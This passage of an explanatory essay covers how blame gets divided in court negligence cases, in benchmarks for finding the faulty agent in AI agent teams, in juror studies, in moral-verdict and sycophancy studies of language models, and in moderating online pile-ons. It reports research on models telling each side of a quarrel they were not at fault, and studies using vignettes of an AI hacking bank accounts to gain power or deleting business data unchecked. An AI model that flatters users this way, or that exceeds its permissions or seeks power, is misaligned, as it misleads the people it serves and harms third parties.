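Xie and colleagues took their reference answers directly from court rulings, which have an authority that annotators lack. A language model extracted the reasoning and the damages from each judgment, and a legally trained annotator checked the results. Given only a description of the task, eight models scored between 13 and 26 out of 100 for liability. The best result, 41.7, came from DeepSeek-R1 with a prompt that set out the steps of a tort analysis. The score covers the choice of liable parties, their shares, the remedies and the legal reasons, so it doesn't measure accuracy on the shares alone. The models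 date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Even a ruling is only one court's answer at one time. If a dataset had included Jackson after the trial, the label would have been 90%, and a model that answered 50% would have scored badly, even though the Supreme Court later adopted that figure.

Sesodia and colleagues did not use percentages. They asked models only what the reviewing court decided, and excluded jury trials as unpredictable. Their measure, F1, combines the share of correct answers that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The best score from the facts and history of the case was 0.48, against 0.27 for random guessing. Adding the precedents the judges relied on did not help. Adding the judges' application of the law raised the best score to 0.70, but the task is then closer to reading comprehension than to prediction.

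This label suits disputes about shares of fault, which can have several acceptable answers, because a court that affirms a division accepts only that the lower court was entitled to reach it. But Sesodia and colleagues also say that human experts should score close to 100% on a good dataset, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that dissents and appeals reveal how subjective legal decisions are. In Jackson, two of the five most senior judges who heard the case would have given the opposite answer.

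### Which agent made the team fail

Failures by teams of AI agents seem easier to judge because the developers have a complete log of what each agent did and can run the team again. The test collection Who&When (2025) assumed that each failure had one decisive error. According to *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), Who&When defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. If several errors qualify, only the earliest counts.

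This is the but-for test with a tie-break, so it finds no decisive error when two agents independently pass on the same wrong date. If a failure required two mistakes together, both are decisive, but the agent that acted first gets all the blame. At the junction, if the courier would have slowed down under a reasonable schedule, the employer would get all the blame, because the schedule came before the speeding.

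In early tests on Who&When, language models were little better than chance at finding the decisive step. Three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 logs for In and colleagues, who argue that the single label was the problem. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, exactly two flagged 27.8% and only one flagged 56.1%. The experts had between five and more than ten years' experience in AI and together spent about 346 hours marking the logs, so it would be hard to attribute their disagreement to inexperience.

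In and colleagues rank the steps in each log by how many experts flagged them. They run a model three times on the log, rank its answers in the same way and compare the two rankings. In the simpler version of their score, let g₁ be the number of experts who flagged the model's top-ranked step, g₂ the number who flagged its next step, and so on. Then

score = (g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …) ÷ (the same sum for the best possible order).

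Suppose three experts flagged step 1, two flagged step 3 and one flagged step 2. A model that ranks the steps in that order scores 1. A model that puts step 3 ahead of step 1 scores

(2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2) ÷ (3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2) = 0.92.

If step 1 were the only correct answer, the same model's first choice would simply be wrong.

When the top five steps in each ranking were counted, six models scored between 0.39 and 0.58 on teams designed by people, compared with 0.24 for random rankings. On automatically designed teams, whose logs were much shorter, the best model scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.42. One older model, o3-mini, did no better than random on these teams, though it did slightly better than random on a version of the score that gives extra weight to the steps most experts flagged.

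Most of the models thus captured much of what the experts thought. In and colleagues conclude that the earlier results reflected a mistaken assumption in the test, not a lack of ability. That is plausible, but ranking several suspects is also easier than naming one exact step. Scoring the same answers on the same logs in both ways would test the claim better.

In and colleagues also found that outputs differed more between models than between repeated runs of one model, and that combining models from different companies matched the experts' rankings better than any single model did. A developer who relies on one model may therefore miss faults that another would detect.

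Some newer methods can blame more than one agent. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of possible errors, such as departing from the task's requirements. For each error, a model reads the whole log and decides whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves it uncertain. The model then names the agent or agents responsible for each supported error. Checking for errors before naming agents helps with coordination failures, which may not be visible in any one agent's messages.

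Matching each faulty agent to its exact error remains hard. A version of the system that Qiao and colleagues trained for this purpose got the best F1 score for these pairs, about 12 out of 100. The same version scored about 60 for naming the faulty agents regardless of the error. A tool like this may be fairly good at identifying which agents were at fault but often wrong about what each of them did.

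BLADE records more than one fault but blames only one step. Guo and colleagues give the example of a team of agents asked which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. One agent's code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but another agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, which the team gave as its answer. BLADE traces which earlier messages each decision relied on, checks whether the decision introduced, passed on or repaired an error, and uses these findings to choose the earliest decisive step. On 1,228 failed runs, it identified that step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a simpler method that read the whole log at once.

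BLADE's intermediate findings could support a fuller answer. If one agent introduces an error and a reviewing agent passes it on, a developer may want to correct the first agent and give the reviewer better instructions for checking. Reporting only the earliest step leaves out the reviewer's failure, even though BLADE may have recorded it.

Some of BLADE's test runs contain failures that researchers injected. The reference labels for these failures are unusually firm, because the researchers know where they put each error. But other agents may also be at fault, such as one that was supposed to check the work and let the error through.

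### Telling mistakes from defensible differences

The experts could have disagreed for two reasons. An expert reading a log of 33 steps, the average for the teams that people designed, may overlook a mistake that another expert correctly flags. Or both may notice the step but disagree about whether the agent should have acted differently. Agreement rates don't distinguish between these cases, so the 56.1% of steps that only one expert flagged can't all be counted as evidence of legitimate differences of view.

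Rerunning the case can expose some mistakes. If an expert says a team of agents should have searched the web before writing code, the developers can make the team search first and then continue. If it still fails in the same way over many runs, the expert was wrong about the effect of that choice. Many runs are necessary because the agents' behaviour varies, and one success may be luck. Guo and colleagues mention two methods built on this idea. AgenTracer trains a model on evidence from replayed runs, and FAMAS estimates each agent's responsibility from repeated runs.

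But reruns may support both experts. If the team succeeds when it searches first and also when it starts with better code, each expert has found a way to prevent the failure. More reruns could show which change works more often, but not which strategy the agents were supposed to follow. Developers can settle that by writing clearer instructions, though they may not need to if they only want the team to work, since either change is enough.

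Overdetermined failures require reruns that correct more than one error at once. When two agents pass on the same wrong date, for example, the developers won't see any difference unless they correct both. The number of possible combinations of corrections grows quickly in a long log, so in practice the developers will have to choose which ones to try.

Nobody can rerun a real road accident, but investigators can often reconstruct one, as the trial judge in Jackson did by calculation. The girl needed another 1.12 seconds to get clear of the car, and she would have had that time if the driver had been going at a reasonable speed. She would also have been safe if she had waited for the car to pass. Her running out and the driver's negligence were therefore joint causes. The appeal courts accepted these calculations, so a perfect simulation would not have narrowed the gap between the 90% and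 50% allocations.

The Shapley value of each party in a two-party case of joint causation is 1/2, which happens to match the Supreme Court's figure. But it would be 1/2 in every such case, and British courts have not divided fault equally whenever both a pedestrian and a driver were careless. The UK Supreme Court cites several examples:

- A 10-year-old who crossed without checking properly bore 20%, because the driver was going at an appropriate speed but failed to notice her.
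- A woman who was walking down the middle of a well-lit road at night bore 40%, after a driver whose ability was impaired by alcohol failed to see her.
- A pedestrian who stepped directly into the path of a car travelling at a reasonable speed bore 70%, because the driver was only slow to react.

These differences reflect how careless each person was, what the courts could expect of them, and how directly each act led to the injury. A rerun can show that a child would have lived if she had looked, but not how much care a child owes herself compared with the care a driver owes her.

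People's reasons can still show whether they disagree about facts or about standards. Suppose two annotators give the van owner at the junction 10% and 40% of the blame. If the second thinks that moving the van would have prevented the collision, they are mistaken, because they have overlooked the missing lights. If both know that moving it would not have prevented the collision, but one thinks that endangering strangers is much worse than endangering oneself, then neither has made a factual error. Annotators could read one another's reasons and answer again, so that anyone who had overlooked something could correct it. The dataset could then keep any remaining differences.

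The experts working with In and colleagues wrote a reason and a better action for every step they flagged, so much of the necessary material already exists. Zhou and Zhang's annotators discussed their disagreements but settled on a single label, so someone who uses the dataset can't tell whether an annotator corrected a mistake or just gave in.

A model's answer could then be checked in the same way as a judge's. It should get the facts right, leave out nothing important and give percentages that fit its reasons. If it says that the courier's speeding was both the strongest cause and the worst fault, it should not give the cyclist the largest share. An answer that passes these checks should get full marks for any figure within the range that informed people continue to defend. That range has to exclude some figures, or every model would pass. The split in Jackson suggests that people will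 also disagree about its limits.

A court must still choose one figure, because the driver has to pay a definite sum. The Supreme Court set 50% by three votes to two, which ended the dispute but did not prove the dissenters wrong. An AI system has no authority to end a dispute, so if it gives a single percentage, it should also list the reasonable judgments that would raise or lower it.

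## When a party is missing or only one side is heard

Sometimes one of the people who caused a loss takes no part in the dispute over it. Suppose the police never trace the owner of the van at the junction. A court or an AI system must still decide what to do with the owner's share of the blame, and the cyclist's award depends heavily on that decision.

| Treatment of the missing van owner | Cyclist recovers (Shapley values) | Cyclist recovers (rescaled degrees) |
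|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps a share, which nobody pays | $66,667 | $50,000 |
| The other two shares grow in proportion | $80,000 | $66,667 |
| The van counts as part of the scene | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The analysis ignores the van | $50,000 | $50,000 |

If the other two shares grow in proportion, the cyclist's rises from 1/6 to 1/5 under the Shapley value, or from 1/4 to 1/3 under the rescaled degrees of responsibility. If the van counts as part of the scene, as it might if its owner were not at fault, the missing lights make no difference and the cyclist's share is zero. If the analysis ignores the van, the missing lights seem to have been necessary for the collision and the cyclist's share becomes 1/2. That last result is wrong because the van was there, but an AI system could easily reach it if nobody mentions the van.

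When a party is insolvent or legally immune, American law usually scales up the other parties' shares, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). In Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman (1983), a California appeal court raised the solvent defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. This method can also increase the victim's share. In Ambriz v. Kress (1983), an injured driver who was 20% at fault had to absorb twice as much of an insolvent defendant's share as a defendant who was 10% at fault.

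Scaling up preserves the ratio between the remaining parties, which makes sense if their faults would have mattered just as much without the missing party. That isn't true at the junction, where the missing lights have a small Shapley value only because the van was also hiding the cyclist. Treating the van as a fixed part of the background accounts for this, but then the cyclist loses nothing for being careless. On Kaiserman's view, the cyclist is just as much to blame whichever method the court uses.

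### When the missing party is an AI system

An AI system may have done the damage, but nobody can sue it and it has no money, so any fault that people assign to it has to go to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues studied where it goes by asking 199 American adults to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. The experiment had three phases:

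1. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100% among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns percentages into payments, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each party might owe.

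In the first phase, 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. They did so in nearly 40% of answers about the leak and the deletion, where the company had also contributed to the harm, but in only about 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. One juror gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone. Jurors who thought everyday AI systems had more of a mind were at most slightly more inclined to blame the system.

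Three jurors gave the same first answer about the manuscript: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. In their second answers, each juror reassigned the AI system's 15% differently.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes on all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| All three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
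| The victim and the user take on more than all of it | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 73% moved some of its fault to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it to the company. Only 27% gave the victim or the user more fault than proportional scaling would have. The 73% figure is a problem only if one thinks the company should answer for everything its system does.

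A good argument for that view is that an employer is liable for an employee's whole share. In Spencer v. Johnson, a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% to the employer's own 45%. Another argument is that the law can treat the AI system as a product, as the European Union will under liability rules that cover products released from 9 December 2026. The smaller figure is more worrying, because those jurors raised the victim's or the user's share relative to the company's. This resembles Elish's cases of operators who absorbed the blame for machines. But the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without learning that the AI system could not bear fault, so some of these jurors may just have changed their minds.

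Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect from the deployer if the user had no money. This would not help when fault is shifted to the victim, because that reduces the award no matter who pays it.

The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their percentages to avoid legal thresholds, such as the one at which a victim recovers nothing. They rarely did. Among 258 answers from jurors who had learned of a threshold, only 10 crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. Learning of a threshold made jurors 3.9 percentage points more likely, on average, to give a final answer on the victim's side of it (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but many answers were too far from a threshold for a small adjustment to cross it.

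The jurors who crossed a threshold did not mention it in their explanations. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the same reasons. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% by assuming that it had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story. The influence of money may therefore be missing from explanations. An AI system could reduce this risk by settling on percentages before it calculates what anyone would pay.

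### People's judgments of the AI system, its user and its developer

Nguyen and colleagues' jurors had to make their percentages total 100. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, instead asked people in Britain and America to rate each party separately from 0 to 100. In every story, someone hacks into bank accounts to make money. The table gives the average blame ratings.

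| What happened | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A human asks an AI system to make money, and it decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| A human tells an AI system to hack, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| An AI system asks a human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 25 |
| An AI system tells a human to hack, and the human does | 87 | 57 |

Whoever chose the crime received more blame, which fits the fault-first view, but people blamed a human more than an AI system in the same role. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see the AI system as less autonomous. But more autonomy did not always bring more blame. An AI system that hacked the accounts as part of its own plan to gain power received a blame rating of 73, about the same as one trying to carry out a harmless request.

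Adding parties to the story also changed the ratings. When people read that the developer had skipped security tests, they rated the developer as a major cause and the user as a lesser one, even though the user had now also left the AI system unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. Another experiment divided the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had made the same harmless request.

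Kaiserman would probably call this the pie fallacy, because one party's rating didn't have to fall when another party appeared. Rating each party separately therefore doesn't settle whom to count. If a company describes its product as five cooperating components, that description may change how much people blame everyone else.

### Hearing only one side

A chatbot usually hears from only one party to a dispute. If the cyclist mentions the speeding and the van but not the missing lights, the collision seems to have two joint causes, neither of them the cyclist's fault. The cyclist would then recover the full $100,000 under the Shapley value, instead of $83,333.

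Much of the evidence on one-sided accounts comes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers can blame the poster, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) counted about 1.26 million of these verdicts, of which 6% blamed everyone and 7% blamed no one. The forum takes its official verdict from the most popular comment. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) found that only about 2% of official verdicts blamed everyone and about 2% blamed no one. The two studies cover different periods and posts, but using only the top comment probably hides some readers' view that the blame was shared.

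Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave the same 10,826 posts to seven language models, which differed enormously.

| Judge | Other person | Poster | Everyone | No one | More information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's official verdict | 76.4% | 17% | about 2% | about 2% | about 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 10.5% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 35.5% | 39.4% | 11.3% |

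These models are now old and most were small, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But they do show that a model can tend to blame everyone or no one regardless of the dispute.

A later study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on 2,939 posts, rewritten in several ways that kept the underlying conflict the same. Changing trivial details altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again. Changing the narration, for instance to the third person, altered 24.3%. Verdicts that blamed everyone were among the least stable, and 50.6% of them changed, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed only the other person.

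In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across the whole set, self-justification raised blame for posters by only 1.9 percentage points, while a report that other people had criticised the poster raised it by 4.3 points. The larger increase could be reasonable if those people knew more about the conflict, but the models couldn't check whether they did.

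The form of the question mattered most. In a sample balanced across verdicts, models that had to choose a verdict blamed the poster alone 38.2% of the time. When they received only the post, with no instructions, they blamed the poster alone in 9.2% of cases and gave no verdict in about a fifth. Most of these replies offered support and practical advice. A second model interpreted the replies, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a model that looks strict in a test may be lenient in conversation.

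### One conflict told from each side

Researchers call it social sycophancy when a model protects a user's self-image at the expense of deserved criticism. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who told an online forum that they had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. Forum users blamed the poster, but GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. On average, the eight models tested cleared posters in 42% of cases where the forum had not.

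Retelling the conflict from the other person's side is a better test than comparing a model's answer with a forum's, because disagreeing with a forum isn't necessarily a mistake. If the model tells each person that they did nothing wrong, it may just be agreeing with whoever is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports this test on 1,000 pairs of stories, using both chat websites and the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use.

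| Model | Cleared both sides through the API | Cleared both sides on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The models had to answer that the narrator was or was not in the wrong, so a model that found nobody to blame had to clear both people. The two versions may also emphasise different facts, and a model can judge each account sensibly without detecting that the two conflict. But all four models read the same pairs, so neither of these can explain the large differences between models, or between the two ways of using the same model.

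Klem and Peters cite a review which found that 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had tested models mainly through APIs. Such tests would understate how often three of these four chatbots tell ordinary users that they are in the right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom talked to an AI system about a real past conflict. It found that agreement from the system made participants less inclined to act for other people's benefit.

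Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through training and found that they were at least 92% as sycophantic before learning from people's preferences between answers as they were afterwards. Many researchers have attributed sycophancy to that stage of training. Larger commercial models may develop differently, but a developer who wants a model to consider the absent party should probably start with the example answers it learns from earlier.

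### Which side comes last

Hearing both sides doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the order in which they are heard can affect the judgment. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. The models rated the likelihood of guilt from 1 to 10, and in some trials they also gave a rating halfway through. The study compared their ratings with results from an earlier experiment on judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

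| Judge | Halfway rating? | Evidence of guilt first | Evidence of guilt last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 |

People and both models gave more weight to whatever came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2, so newer models may be less vulnerable. Giving a rating halfway through increased the effect in people, but it made GPT-4o's final ratings higher in both orders. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect of order but did not remove it. Other instructions did not reliably help.

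These cases were about whether someone had committed a crime, not how to divide blame, but an AI mediator that reads statements one after another could have the same weakness. It could read them in both orders and treat any difference between its conclusions as a sign of uncertainty. It should also avoid forming a view after reading only the first.

### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive public issues. Claude may decline to give its view, but it should do so openly rather than give a vague or falsely balanced answer. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to change their position merely to agree with the user. On subjective questions, they can explain their assumptions and give reasons.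 Neither document requires a model to stay neutral in a quarrel between flatmates, and both count against telling each flatmate in turn that they are not to blame.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also consider whether it would be a direct or a distant cause of harm, and how much its help would add to what is freely available. Anthropic sets a higher standard for harm that Claude does directly than for harm that happens through another person's free choice. It gives the example that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, though both may have done something wrong.

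These rules are for deciding whether to help, and some of them would work poorly for assigning blame afterwards. If a user could easily find the same information elsewhere, a refusal may protect nobody. But a model that used this reasoning after an accident to assess its own part in it would be too lenient with itself, like the courier who excuses speeding by saying a colleague would have driven just as fast.

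### Whether to give a verdict

A model that has heard only one side can most safely give a firm verdict when that verdict goes against the person asking. People tend to leave out facts that make them look bad, so if the cyclist mentions riding without lights, it is probably true. The cyclist's claim that the courier was speeding is less certain, because the courier has had no chance to answer it. The verdict should depend on what the cyclist did, not on how guilty the cyclist feels or what friends have said.

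In most other cases, a conditional verdict is better. A chatbot could tell the cyclist that the courier and the van owner seem to be at fault, but that the cyclist shares the blame if the bicycle had no lights. It should mention only conditions that would significantly change the verdict, or the answer will be too cautious to use. Users can also tell from the conditions which answer would help them, so an insurer should look for evidence about the lights instead of relying on the claimant's word.

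If the model offers sympathy and advice instead of a verdict, the user may well take that as agreement, so declining to judge is less neutral than it looks. The model should still decline when someone plans to use its answer to punish a person who hasn't been heard. If a manager asks whether to dismiss the courier because of the cyclist's complaint, the model should recommend getting the courier's account first and asking him whether he could have met the schedule without speeding.

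## Online harm made of many small posts

A manager can ask the courier for his side of the story, but a moderator dealing with an online pile-on would have to hear from hundreds of people, most of whom wrote one short reply that broke no rule.

Suppose a teacher suggests online that her town turn a car park into a playground. A radio presenter with 200,000 followers reposts this and adds, "Guess who wants your parking space." Of his followers, 20 send her an abusive reply and 500 send a mild one such as "Terrible idea", and she closes her account. None of them would have seen her post without him. Suppose also that an abusive reply distresses her as much as ten mild ones, and that she leaves if the total reaches the equivalent of 400 mild replies. The total is 20 × 10 + 500 = 700. Even if moderators had removed every abusive reply immediately, the 500 mild ones would have driven her away.

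### Why moderators miss the total

Moderators and automated filters usually compare one post at a time with the rules. Researchers tend to do the same, according to *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Definitions of bullying stress repetition and an imbalance of power, but many computational studies just look for offensive posts. That approach would miss many people replying "Terrible idea" to the same person, because no single reply is offensive. In the data for *Will I Get Hate Speech* (2025), 16.3% of 153,144 replies were abusive, so a perfect filter for abuse would have left most of the replies in place, though some of the remaining ones were probably friendly.

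User reports don't solve the problem, because each one usually concerns a single post too. Meta relies on them partly because bullying is hard to detect automatically, as its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains. Even many reports may not be enough. In *Dehumanizing speech against a woman* (2024), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, describes a post that Meta at first left up, although users reported it over 500 times and more than two million people may have seen it.

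### Meta's rules on mass harassment

Some rules take account of what other people post. In June 2021, Facebook staff proposed a framework in *Brigading & Mass Harassment* that rates four features of a pile-on by their likely impact on the target.

| Feature | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Private individuals | Public figures and accounts with a wide reach | State-linked or adversarial networks |
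| Coordination | None | Calls to action or encouragement | Extensive or covert organisation |
| Behaviour | Permitted posts in public | Objectionable posts in private spaces such as inboxes | Posts that break the rules or attack a protected characteristic |
| Target | Companies and governments | Any individual | People especially vulnerable to a pile-on, such as minors |

Under the policy it announced that October, Meta removes coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, even if each post would be acceptable on its own. Meta's current *Bullying and Harassment* policy lists minors, election officials, human rights defenders and several other groups as being at heightened risk. For everyone else, Meta removes directed mass harassment only in personal spaces such as inboxes and profiles, and only if the posts break its bullying rules for private individuals or are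 objectionable and based on a protected characteristic.

The teacher belongs to none of the listed groups, so "Terrible idea" would stay up. If she were an election official, Meta could remove the mild replies too, but only if someone had directed people to send them, and the presenter never asked anyone to reply. The policy is aimed at campaigns and does little about criticism that builds up without coordination. It may also be hard to apply to campaigns, since the Facebook staff acknowledged that there was no widely accepted way to detect or measure brigading, their term for a coordinated pile-on.

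In a related case, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's permanent ban on an account that had threatened a journalist with severe violence. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Board's summary, notes that the account had apparently gained its large following through conspiratorial posts and the harassment of prominent people. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, points out that the journalist had to use her contacts inside Meta to get the posts reviewed. Because the ban was for one user's own threats, the case offers little guidance on what Meta should do about 500 people who each wrote something mild.

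### Large accounts and their followers

Marwick (2021), in *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement*, interviewed 28 people who had experienced online harassment and nine who worked on safety at social media companies. She describes a common pattern in which someone accuses the target of violating a moral norm, an account with many followers spreads the accusation, and the followers attack. The target often responds by posting less or avoiding the subject. One interviewee had criticised the films of a screenwriter, who reposted her remark to about a million followers with a derogatory comment. The platform did not suspend him.

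Marwick concludes that people with larger audiences bear more responsibility if their posts silence others. She also tried to recruit harassers, but none would take part, so her interviews are better evidence of what happened to the targets than of what the large accounts intended.

*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which celebrities' messages reduced reposts of hate. This is evidence that prominent people can influence what an audience posts. It makes it harder for the presenter to claim that he had no influence over his followers, although the experiment didn't measure how much a mocking repost would increase abuse.

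People targeted by hostile posts can also direct a crowd at the person who posted them. Shim and Jhaver (2025), in *The Pin of Shame*, studied content creators who pin a hostile comment where their followers will see it. The followers often shame the commenter, which the creators regarded as a fair punishment. A moderator who arrives after the shaming has begun might take the creator for the instigator and the commenter for the victim.

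Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025), in *The Chilling*, trained a model to classify replies to journalists on Twitter as coming from attackers, supporters or bystanders. When attackers wrote more than 80% of the replies to a post, the journalist typically took about a day longer to post again than when no attackers replied. This is a correlation, and some journalists may have paused for other reasons. The attackers also tended to reply to like-minded users on similar topics. Wang and colleagues call this "implicit coordination" because they have no direct evidence that the attackers planned together. Such a pattern may justify protecting the journalist, but it doesn't prove the shared intention that would make each attacker an accomplice of the others.

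### Models that read whole conversations

In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Wikipedia moderators describe reading an entire discussion before they act, because they don't want to treat a user who was provoked like the user who provoked them. A language model could read hundreds of replies much faster, but there is little evidence on whether models can identify who started a conflict or distinguish retaliation from attack.

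In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues used Instagram messages donated by 26 teenagers. For each message, an open model from Meta read the previous 50 messages and decided whether the message was harassment. The model then reviewed its positive answers more cautiously. Human annotators labeled 40 of the 7,525 messages as harassment. The system found 24 of these and raised 109 false alarms. An older classifier that read each message alone found 13 and raised 135 false alarms. The improvement could come from the context, the newer model or both.

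Lu and colleagues left out the 7,076 labelled messages that the teenagers themselves had sent, to study harassment directed at the teenagers. The test therefore can't show whether the system would flag a victim who retaliated.

A second study suggests that it might. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they". All seven language models in the study had this tendency. Yue and Vance didn't look at victims separately, but a teacher answering her critics will naturally write "you", while a critic's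 comment like "Terrible idea" doesn't contain the word.

Giving a model more context doesn't reliably correct its errors. Human raters found the news comments slightly less toxic as threads got deeper, but Haiku rated them more toxic, because deeper replies address other users more often. When Yue and Vance also gave Haiku the comment that each reply was answering, its error grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of replies. *Context Matters* (2025), however, reports that including the surrounding conversation greatly improved the detection of abusive replies. Developers should therefore test whether context helps their own model, and the test should include replies from the people being targeted.

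The reference labels for such a test would be hard to write. *Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram* (2025) sorts comments by the commenter's role, including bullies, aggressive victims and people who defend a victim aggressively. Annotators' votes tied on 40% of 35,364 comments. If a bullying comment might have come from either a bully or an aggressive victim, the tie-break rule was to label it as the victim's, so a model's score on retaliation would depend partly on that rule.

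Artificial conversations would be easier to label but could make victims and bullies too easy to tell apart. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that victims' supporters used defensive language at a rate of about 25% in real bullying conversations. In conversations written by xAI's model Grok, their rate of apologies and defensive language was 99%, while the bullies' was zero. A model could learn to identify victims in Grok's conversations from these cues and still misjudge real victims who swear at their attackers.

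### Who is to blame for the pile-on

The five positions lead to very different verdicts on the teacher's case. The table applies four of them. It uses the Shapley value to divide the fixed total, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility to measure the effect on the outcome.

| Position | Presenter | Each abusive replier | Each mild critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | 43% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
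| Effect on the outcome | 1 | 1/121 | 1/121 |
| Separate judgment | To blame for exposing her to the crowd, if he could foresee the result | To blame for the abuse, however many others joined in | Not to blame for an ordinary opinion |
| Fault first | Depends on what he intended and knew | Clearly to blame | Little or no blame |

If the contributors join in a random order, the presenter completes the conditions for her departure only when the replies before him total at least 400 of the 700 units of distress. That happens in about 43% of the orders, so his share is about 43%. The repliers divide the rest roughly in proportion to the distress each caused. As a group, the mild critics get 41% and the abusive repliers only 16%.

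The presenter's degree of responsibility is 1 because the pile-on would not have happened without his repost. If the repost is taken as given, a mild critic becomes decisive only if the total falls to 400, which requires removing all 20 abusive replies and 100 mild ones. That is 120 changes, so the critic's degree is 1/121. An abusive replier's degree is also 1/121, because they become decisive once the other 19 abusive replies and 101 mild ones are removed. Weighting the replies by distress would make the abusive replier's degree ten times the critic's.

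These numbers are useful for deciding how to protect the teacher, because they show that the mild replies did much of the damage, but they are a poor measure of blame. Unlike Parfit's harmless torturers, who each know what the machines do, most of the critics could not have known how many others would reply. A critic who scrolled past 400 similar replies before adding another is more to blame. The presenter is also more to blame if his earlier reposts led to abuse, because he had then been warned, as the van owner was by his neighbour.

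People who think organisations can be held responsible would also blame the platform, which may have promoted the repost and given the teacher no easy way to slow the replies. They would not blame the 520 repliers as a group, because a crowd has no procedure for making decisions.

### Removing posts and penalising people

A platform can remove a post without blaming anyone, just as a council can tow a broken-down van without accusing its owner. Less drastically, it could hide most of the replies from the teacher while leaving them visible to others, or limit how many strangers can reply to her in an hour. But a strike or a ban penalises a person, so it should depend on what that person did and knew.

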